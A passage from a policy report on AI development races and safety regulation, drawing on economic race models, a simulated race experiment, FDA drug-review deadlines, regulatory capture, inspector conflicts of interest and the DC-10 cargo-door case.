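N is the number of developers, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the main example, the common rule's hurdle is 0.25% a month. The racing hurdle is about 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for the discount rate, 0.5% for the danger that each developer ignores, and 7.5% for the contest. The percentages measure cumulative danger, which is not quite the same as the probability of a catastrophe.

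| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
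| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from the common rule, or 91%. If developers first had to count all the danger they added, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the 69 points. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other, since a developer that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize.

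The race speeds up as more developers join because each one has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that adding a developer does not increase the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

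Complete openness has the opposite effect. If every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's findings would speed up the whole industry. The model then predicts the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, publication would be less effective because developers could delay publishing or keep some findings private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to the published findings.

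### How far Gan's results depend on the assumptions

The 18 months are an input to the model and, like the 75% risk, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, not from measurements. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, then set how decisive the contest was so that they would. The model's result of 69 months depends on these choices. If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take 29.4 months and carry a 49% risk.

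The contest also matters less when the danger is lower. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that difference if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, will produce the assumed 50% research share.

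The common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff, which leaves out the benefits to their customers and the losses to everyone else, so the 69 months are not an estimate of the best timetable for society either.

In the model, developers cannot choose how much safety work to do, which is its most important limitation for release decisions. It shows why they might develop faster, but not whether they would shorten the tests before a release. Gan calculates that when a rule raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, while capability research rises from 50% to 75% of computing power. A testing requirement could have a similar side effect if developers used the added safety to justify moving faster.

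### When companies would slow down by themselves

Companies that can respond to each other may not need a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction, g, of the firms' maximum speed. A catastrophe is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

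If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)·α but recovers (1 − g)·β because its rival has slowed too. If the danger from racing is below the difference, (1 − g)·(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)·α, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival does not, so constant racing cannot last.

Between these limits, both racing and slowing down are stable. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they slowed to keep pace with safety, but neither can bring that about alone. Faster safety research and greater patience both make a slowdown easier to sustain, but a developer that needs to raise money within months has little reason to be patient.

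Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose a firm can hide its internal progress for six months. If g is 0.5 and the firm secretly races while its rival keeps to the slower pace, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could reduce the temptation to race secretly.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model could not react to what they learned. Information about a rival's position may encourage a developer to cut safety, while timely evidence that the rival has slowed down may persuade it to slow down too. In Gan's model, openness instead means that developers share the technology itself.

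Companies may keep racing even when they expect to lose from it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). In the model, firms spend more on speed as the number of competitors grows. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm that left the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

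The number of firms also determines whether extra money reduces the risk. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With fewer firms than that, each may spend part of the money on safety, and the risk can fall. The evidence that companies with more cash have fewer accidents may therefore not apply in a crowded race, where they may spend the cash on speed.

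Competition law is a practical obstacle to any agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that American developers may avoid joint testing or an agreed pause because authorities could treat either as illegal cooperation between competitors. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage them.

### An experiment with a simulated race

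Researchers can't randomly assign rivals to real AI developers, but they can observe how people behave in a game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. From the sixth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

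A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned. The researchers set the maximum risk of this loss at 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's actual risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development. In the 60% group, a player who chose it in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. People made more unsafe choices in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

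The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and each step of lead reduced the odds of that choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, players who were ahead were no more cautious.

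The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. In the simpler analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association does not prove cause, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the game.

The experiment shows that people often accept a personal risk to move faster, and that they tend to match an unsafe opponent. It cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every participant had a competitor. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen it for the money rather than to win the race. Setbacks harmed only the player, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the company. Real developers have lawyers, boards and regulators, who may restrain them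 or add to the pressure.

### Whether a leader can afford to wait

A developer well ahead of its rivals could use the lead to test for longer. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the leader's safety work rises directly with its lead, and a large enough lead eliminates the danger. If so, strong competition is dangerous mainly when the competitors are close.

Fudenberg and Koh add conditions to this argument. In their model, a leader may pause at the edge of safety while its rival catches up, provided that both will then continue at a safe pace. If the rival intends to race regardless, waiting only loses the lead. In one of their examples, a leader facing such a rival earns about 1.5% less by waiting than by racing immediately. The leader may also keep racing if safety is far behind, because the wait would be too long and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

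The effect of the leader's caution depends on whether others follow. According to UChicago Harris's account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a company that can convincingly commit to caution should cause its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a more limited response. When one of three equal developers reduces its capability research from 50% to 0.06% of its computing power, the others reduce theirs only to 35%. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Some developers have anticipated this problem in their safety frameworks, which allow them to relax their own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones.

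A developer also has to know that it is ahead. The lead that matters for testing is the time until a rival can release a comparable model. The developer can only estimate this, because rivals' released models show what they were willing to sell some time ago, and another company may already be running a more capable model internally.

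## Regulatory capture and the review of medicines

A regulator can ease the pressure to race by making every company test for the same minimum time, so that none loses customers to a rival that tested less. But each company would still gain if the regulator lowered the minimum or overlooked a failed test, so each has a reason to influence the regulator. Medicines are a good place to look for such influence because public records show when the FDA approved each drug and which drugs later proved dangerous.

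### What counts as capture

The best-known account of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest, is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because the state can keep out new competitors and keep prices high. A few companies with a lot at stake also find it easier to organise than millions of customers who each lose a little.

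Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained in 1991 how an industry could win over the officials who supervise it. Officials learn things about a company that the legislature does not know, and they can do the company a favour by keeping quiet. Let R be what the company gains from their silence. Suppose that a favour worth $1 to an official costs the company $(1 + λ), because a future job or a pleasant trip is a less efficient payment than cash. An official who cares only about personal gain will report honestly if honesty brings a reward of at least:

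R/(1 + λ)

Laffont and Tirole wrote about companies that hide low costs from a price regulator, but their reasoning also applies to safety testing. Suppose an official finds a fault that would delay a product by six months, and each month costs the company $0.2 billion, as in the earlier example. The official's silence is then worth $1.2 billion to the company. Even if favours cost the company ten times what they are worth to the official, the agency would need to offer a reward of $120 million to keep the official honest. No agency pays that much, so agencies have to rely on professional pride, fear of prosecution and checks by colleagues. Laffont and Tirole proposed reducing how much companies stand to gain or lose from an official's decision.

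These theories explain why capture might happen, but a claim that it has happened needs more evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show:

- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to dispute
- that policy moved away from it and towards the interests of the industry
- that the industry meant to bring about this change, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

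An industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation leaves some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss cite American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large companies stopped opposing the limits once they had paid to comply, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they wanted to keep out newcomers who would face the same expense. But the limits might also have lasted because the public supported them or because Congress finds it hard to change any law.

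A famous letter from 1892 is similarly weak evidence. Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though scholars have often cited it as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline industry. Even there, they question the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the problem.

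People also disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, the FDA serves the public when it approves only drugs that companies have shown to be safe and effective, as American law requires.

Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. Stigler's followers often recommended deregulation as soon as they found signs of capture, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep competitors out. In safety testing, the more obvious danger is what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them.

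### Other reasons for a lenient review

A regulator may approve a dangerous product without having been captured. The evidence that would support each explanation is different.

| Explanation | How it leads to a lenient review | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Companies press officials for easier treatment | Lobbying, offers or threats, followed by changed decisions |
| Understaffing | Reviewers have too little time to check the evidence | More mistakes when workloads rise, whichever company applies |
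| Reliance on the industry's expertise | Only the company's staff understand the product well enough | Officials accept the company's analysis because they cannot repeat it |
| Political orders | Elected leaders demand a result or a date | Instructions from politicians, even against the industry's wishes |

The causes can overlap. An industry might lobby to keep its regulator's budget small, and understaffing would then be a result of capture. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's staff do checks on the regulator's behalf. This may begin as a sensible use of expertise and later give the company too much influence. The Covid-19 vaccines show why politicians and industry need separate rows, because in 2020 the White House wanted an early authorisation while the manufacturers publicly promised to finish their trials.

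### Fees and deadlines for new drugs

In the two decades before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a drug. Patients' groups and manufacturers complained that it approved good drugs too slowly. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on staff. In return, the FDA agreed to review nine out of ten applications by set deadlines or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

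The original deadline was 12 months for most drugs and six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments. In 1997 Congress renewed the law and the standard deadline fell to ten months. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the decline to the fee laws, mostly in the first five years.

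The fees that drug companies pay to help fund the FDA reward it for deciding quickly rather than for approving drugs. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. A company pays the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and either decision counts toward meeting the review deadline. Any influence the industry gains comes more from the FDA's need for continued funding and from negotiating review targets with the agency every five years.

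### Approvals just before the deadline

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review.

Priority drugs under the six-month deadline were about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the likelihood had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, unusually few approvals came in month six. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 under the first deadline and in month ten after the deadline moved. This shift is good evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching, because the difficulty of reviewing a drug would not have changed with the deadline.

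It is harder to establish whether those approvals were also more dangerous. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label, were 4.4 times as high.

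Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the data and the findings in a letter to the same journal. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their figures but stood by their conclusion. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and a longer period:

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with other drugs |
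|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times |
| Manufacturer discontinues a form of the drug | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. These drugs also had more safety alerts.

Reviewers might take longer over drugs that worry them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of drugs already treating the disease and the company's experience. The comparison group also included drugs that missed their deadlines, which should be at least as difficult. Reviewers may still notice problems not reflected in these measures. A 2017 study by a group that included Nardinelli and Lanthier also casts doubt on the link between deadlines and safety problems,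 so the effect on safety is less certain than the effect on timing.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from rushing the final stage of a review. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that a close deadline leaves less time to discuss warnings and instructions for doctors. A drug may be worth approving but still hurt patients if its label recommends too high a dose. An earlier model in *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) also implies that cutting a month from a long review may change little, while cutting a month from an already short one could do much more damage.

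### The December rush

Officials also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than twice the average for other months. The FDA approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the other ten-day periods.

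Cohen and colleagues conclude that approvals rise in December because officials try to finish pending work before a natural break in the calendar. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in East Asia but not in the West. Official deadlines cannot easily explain the December rush, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries, whereas the rush occurs in all of them. A wish to impress Congress with annual totals would have produced a rush in September, when the US government's financial year ends.

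Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than others for the same disease. December drugs had even more such reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals came that month. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that officials saved novel drugs for the end of the year. They also tested whether companies timed risky applications to come due in December. Drugs with a December due date were no more dangerous than others, which suggests that the actual date of approval matters.

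Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure of safety. A popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the illness. The American result held after controlling for market size, but with the fullest controls for disease and year, the American estimate was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The European estimate was more precise.

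Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of deaths. The United States and the European Union together approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month had about 1,200 adverse-effect reports. A 20% excess would therefore mean about 18,500 extra reports a year. Since 7.6% of American reports involved a death, that gives roughly 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raised the figure to 9,000. Both figures depend on the assumption that every extra report reflects harm from a hurried review, so they are better as an indication of scale than as a count of victims.

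### Capture or deadline pressure

The evidence on American drug review meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The law provides a standard of public interest, and if the safety findings are right, deadlines moved some decisions away from it. But the test also requires that industry action caused the harm, and nothing in these studies shows companies persuading reviewers to ignore a danger. Reviewers can clear their desks before Thanksgiving without any persuasion from companies.

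Companies influenced the law itself. They wanted faster reviews, agreed to pay for them and helped negotiate the targets. An industry can capture regulation by shaping a law as well as by influencing the officials who apply it, so capture is a serious possibility. But patients' groups also campaigned for speed, and earlier access to treatment is a public benefit. Manufacturers may also have gained less than they hoped, because a withdrawn drug reduces its maker's sales and damages the company's reputation. The fee laws look more like a compromise between speed and safety than strong capture, and deadline pressure explains the timing of approvals better than either.

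Replacing officials or cutting their ties to industry would help if companies had captured the reviewers, but it would not end the December rush if the calendar causes the mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs an agency can approve in one month, or taking a second look in January at those approved during a rush. More staff could also help, although a larger agency might still leave decisions until the last moment.

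### What patients gained from faster review

Patients may also die while a useful drug waits for approval if review is slow. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee laws saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000 years, assuming that the laws were responsible for every such withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. They also estimated that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion.

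These figures favour faster review by a wide margin, but the limit on harm may be too low because it rests on reports of adverse effects. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The painkiller Vioxx shows how much this can matter. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used patients' medical records to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

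If 44% of those cases were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone would account for 620,000 to 990,000 lost years, more than Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the gains. Another FDA official criticised Graham's figures because they came from a model rather than a count of deaths. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, because the results of the large trial that revealed a marked excess of heart attacks came out in 2000, the year after approval.

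The balance therefore depends heavily on what the FDA would have done with more time. If a few extra months would have led it to reject Vioxx or restrict its use, the fee laws may have caused more loss of life than they prevented. If the extra time would not have changed the decision, patients gained a great deal from the faster review. An average over many drugs can hide this problem, because one mistake with a very popular drug can outweigh years of good decisions.

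### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a programme in which review speed depends partly on government policy. A company with a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher can expect a decision within one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The FDA offered vouchers to companies whose drugs address a health crisis or an unmet medical need, but also to companies that make drugs in the United States or lower their prices. Staff from different parts of the agency review the data and then discuss the application at a one-day meeting.

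The FDA named the first nine products in October 2025. On 6 November it named six more, including obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. On the same day, the White House announced that both companies had agreed to lower their prices. In December the FDA announced the first approval under the programme, for a version of the antibiotic Augmentin made in Tennessee. Doctors had used the medicine for many years, so its quick approval is little evidence of how well such a fast review would detect problems in a new drug.

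Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed decisions on some other drugs with vouchers after reviewers raised questions about safety or effectiveness. This suggests that reviewers could still slow the process. The programme's safety record will take much longer to judge, because doctors may need years to discover a rare side effect and only a few drugs have vouchers.

The vouchers look more like political direction than capture, since the government set the priorities and in some cases obtained lower prices in return. But the vouchers also raise R, the amount a company can gain from an official's goodwill. If a drug would earn $100 million a month, a decision eight months earlier could add $800 million in sales, which makes lobbying for a voucher worthwhile. An administration that has announced a price agreement may also be embarrassed if its regulator then rejects the drug.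 Neither possibility proves that the FDA has lowered its standards, but both are reasons to have different people award the vouchers and judge the evidence.

### Political connections and deaths at work

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), by Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, provides stronger evidence of improper influence. It compares worker deaths at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries, counting a company as connected if a senior executive had previously held a high government post. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of those at other companies.

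A dangerous company might hire a former official because it expects trouble, so simply comparing connected companies with others could mislead. Fisman and Wang also compared each company with itself as connected executives joined and left, and found the same pattern. Safety inspectors reported fewer major violations at connected companies, but only in years without a fatal accident. Inspectors apparently overlooked problems at these companies until someone died.

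The link was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to be promoted. This matches Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, because these officials had more to gain from honest enforcement. Fatal accidents reduced connected companies' share prices, and their well-connected executives often left afterwards.

The study comes closer to meeting the test for capture than the research on American drugs does, because safe workplaces are clearly in the public interest and enforcement appears to have shifted in favour of particular companies. But the study lacks direct evidence of what the executives asked for or what officials received in return. It also concerns favours to individual companies, whereas Stigler wrote about rules that benefit a whole industry.

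### Staff who move between regulator and industry

An industry may also gain influence when staff move between its companies and their regulator, a pattern often called the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job with a company may treat it leniently. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) studied FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised drug companies. Their study shows that such moves are common, but not that they changed any review.

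Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might hire them. Later inventors cited these patents less often, a sign of lower quality. Examiners were most lenient in years when the firms were hiring, which makes it harder to explain the leniency by the quality of the firms' inventions.

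The prospect of a private job can also lead officials to enforce rules more strictly, to demonstrate their skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined private law firms that defended such cases had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, although the pattern was less favourable among lawyers based in Washington. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found that financial companies took less risk after hiring former regulators. The companies may have wanted advice on complying with the rules rather than help in avoiding them.

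The difference may lie in what future employers value. Law firms want people who can win cases, which an enforcer can demonstrate by being strict, whereas patent applicants want patents, so an examiner can please them by approving their applications. A general ban on industry jobs for drug and safety reviewers could therefore prevent some favours, but it could also deter experts who want the option of moving to industry later. A waiting period before reviewers can work for a company whose product they assessed would address the more specific risk that they favour a possible future employer.

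### Who pays the checker

Governments often let a company hire a private inspector instead of sending an official. The inspector then earns money from the company it is supposed to judge, and may lose the contract for reporting a problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this conflict of interest in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013.

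The trial involved 473 industrial plants that had to submit pollution audits. Control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most. Honest audits evidently made owners expect that the regulator would find out about violations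 and act.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, other differences between the plants are very unlikely to explain the result. But they changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from assigning auditors at random or repeating measurements. An AI developer that picks and pays its own outside evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest, but its tests have fewer agreed limits that others could check the results against.

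Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) examined 28 million vehicle-emission tests from more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a vehicle, since the driver could easily go elsewhere next time. State price caps left stations less room to compete on price, so leniency became a way to attract business, especially for new entrants.

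Unlike the Gujarat trial, the New York study did not assign competitors at random, and areas with many stations may differ in other ways. The vehicles there might be newer, although that would not explain why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave. A wider choice of suppliers usually benefits customers, but here it also helped drivers find a tester who would pass a polluting car. A regulator that licenses more private checkers to shorten a queue can avoid this problem by assigning them itself and repeating a sample of their tests.

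## Certification of the DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A case study of a single aircraft has no control group, but investigators can often find out who knew about a danger and why they did not act. They did so for the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases, an accident revealed the defect, the model stayed in service, and a later crash with the same cause killed everyone on board. Each defect caused 346 deaths, the DC-10's in one crash and the 737 MAX's in two.

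### The DC-10, the L-1011 and the rescues of 1971

In 1966 American Airlines asked manufacturers for a large airliner that could use shorter runways than the Boeing 747. McDonnell Douglas offered the DC-10 and Lockheed the L-1011 TriStar. Both had three engines and carried similar numbers of passengers, so airlines could choose whichever was cheaper or available sooner. The DC-10 first flew in August 1970, less than three months before the L-1011.

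Lockheed then fell behind because of its engine supplier. Rolls-Royce had promised the L-1011's engines at a fixed price, but developing them cost far more than it had planned, and the company went bankrupt on 4 February 1971. The British government took over the engine business but would pay to finish the engine only if the US government made sure Lockheed survived to buy it. Lockheed was already short of cash after losses on military contracts. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of Lockheed's bank loans, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. President Nixon signed the law on 9 August 1971, four days after the DC-10 carried its first paying passengers. The L-1011 entered service the following April.

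The guarantee protected Lockheed's shareholders as well as its lenders, so in the earlier model it reduced the owners' loss ℓ. Yet McDonnell Douglas, which received no such rescue, built the aircraft with the dangerous door.

### The cargo door and the informal agreement

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. An electric motor closed the latches, and a handle then slid locking pins behind them. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins should have jammed and stopped the handle from moving. In a ground test in May 1970, a cargo door blew open and part of the cabin floor collapsed. McDonnell Douglas added a small vent door meant to keep the aircraft from pressurising until the pins were in place. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the DC-10 in July 1971.

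On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off at about 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), a baggage handler had been unable to close the door handle normally and had forced it with his knee. The latches were not fully closed, but the cockpit warning light stayed off. When the door came off, air rushed out of the hold and the cabin floor above partly collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor. The crew landed safely, and 11 of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

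McDonnell Douglas already knew of problems with the doors. Two weeks earlier it had advised airlines to fit thicker wiring to the latch motors, because three airlines had reported that the motors sometimes failed. It described the problem as a cause of flight delays. The advice came in a service bulletin, which airlines did not have to follow, and American Airlines had not yet done the work.

The NTSB recommended a lock that could not appear closed unless the pins were in place, and protection for the floor against a sudden loss of pressure. FAA staff began drafting an airworthiness directive, which would have made changes mandatory. But according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, and the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, Jackson McGowen, reached a "gentlemen's agreement" that the company would issue more service bulletins instead.

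Accounts differ on who started the discussion. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) reports that Shaffer became personally involved and spoke to McGowen. According to Pilotfriend, an aviation enthusiasts' website, McGowen approached Shaffer because he feared that a directive would hurt sales. The evidence for McGowen's motive is therefore weaker than the evidence for the agreement.

Dan Applegate, an engineering director at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage, wrote a memorandum 15 days after the Windsor accident. He warned that cargo doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on, partly because the company might then have had to pay for a redesign.

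On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the control cables broke, and the aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville. The door's lock was out of adjustment, and the FAA's account of the crash explains that the handler could have closed the door without unusual force. He said he had closed it as he always did. McDonnell Douglas had delivered the aircraft without finishing work to strengthen the linkage, which one of its own bulletins required, although factory records showed the work as complete. *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008) reproduces the official investigators' conclusion that all these risks had been evident since the Windsor accident and that no effective correction had followed.

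The FAA then ordered changes to the doors. Its *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975) shows that the agency had amended the order four times by December 1975.

### What the rescued company shows

Lockheed's better door is not evidence that rescues make companies careful, because both manufacturers had designed their doors and flown their aircraft before Congress voted on the guarantee. Lockheed might have expected help earlier because it was a major defence supplier, but there is no sign that this influenced its engineers. The company was not careful in everything, either. It later admitted paying bribes abroad, including in Japan to win orders for the L-1011. The comparison shows only that a rescue is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to release a dangerous product.

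The guarantee might have affected McDonnell Douglas instead. In the banking research, protecting one bank could reduce its rivals' profits and lead them to take more risk. The guarantee kept a close competitor in the market, and the L-1011 entered service less than two months before the Windsor accident, so an embarrassing directive would have come at a bad time for McDonnell Douglas. This could plausibly explain the informal agreement, but no document shows that the guarantee played a part, and it cannot explain the design of the door, which came before the guarantee.

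The agreement comes closer to regulatory capture, because Shaffer, the head of the FAA, dropped a compulsory order after speaking to the company it would have affected. However, the FAA also had a legal duty at that time to promote civil aviation, which Congress removed in 1996, and Shaffer may have believed bulletins would get the doors repaired sooner. A compulsory order might not have helped if the factory had again recorded unfinished work as complete. The redesign the NTSB wanted would have offered better protection, because nobody could have closed the handle on an unlocked door.

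### Why Boeing updated the 737

The most detailed history of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The committee report's conclusions therefore deserve some caution, but many of its facts come from Boeing's emails and meeting notes.

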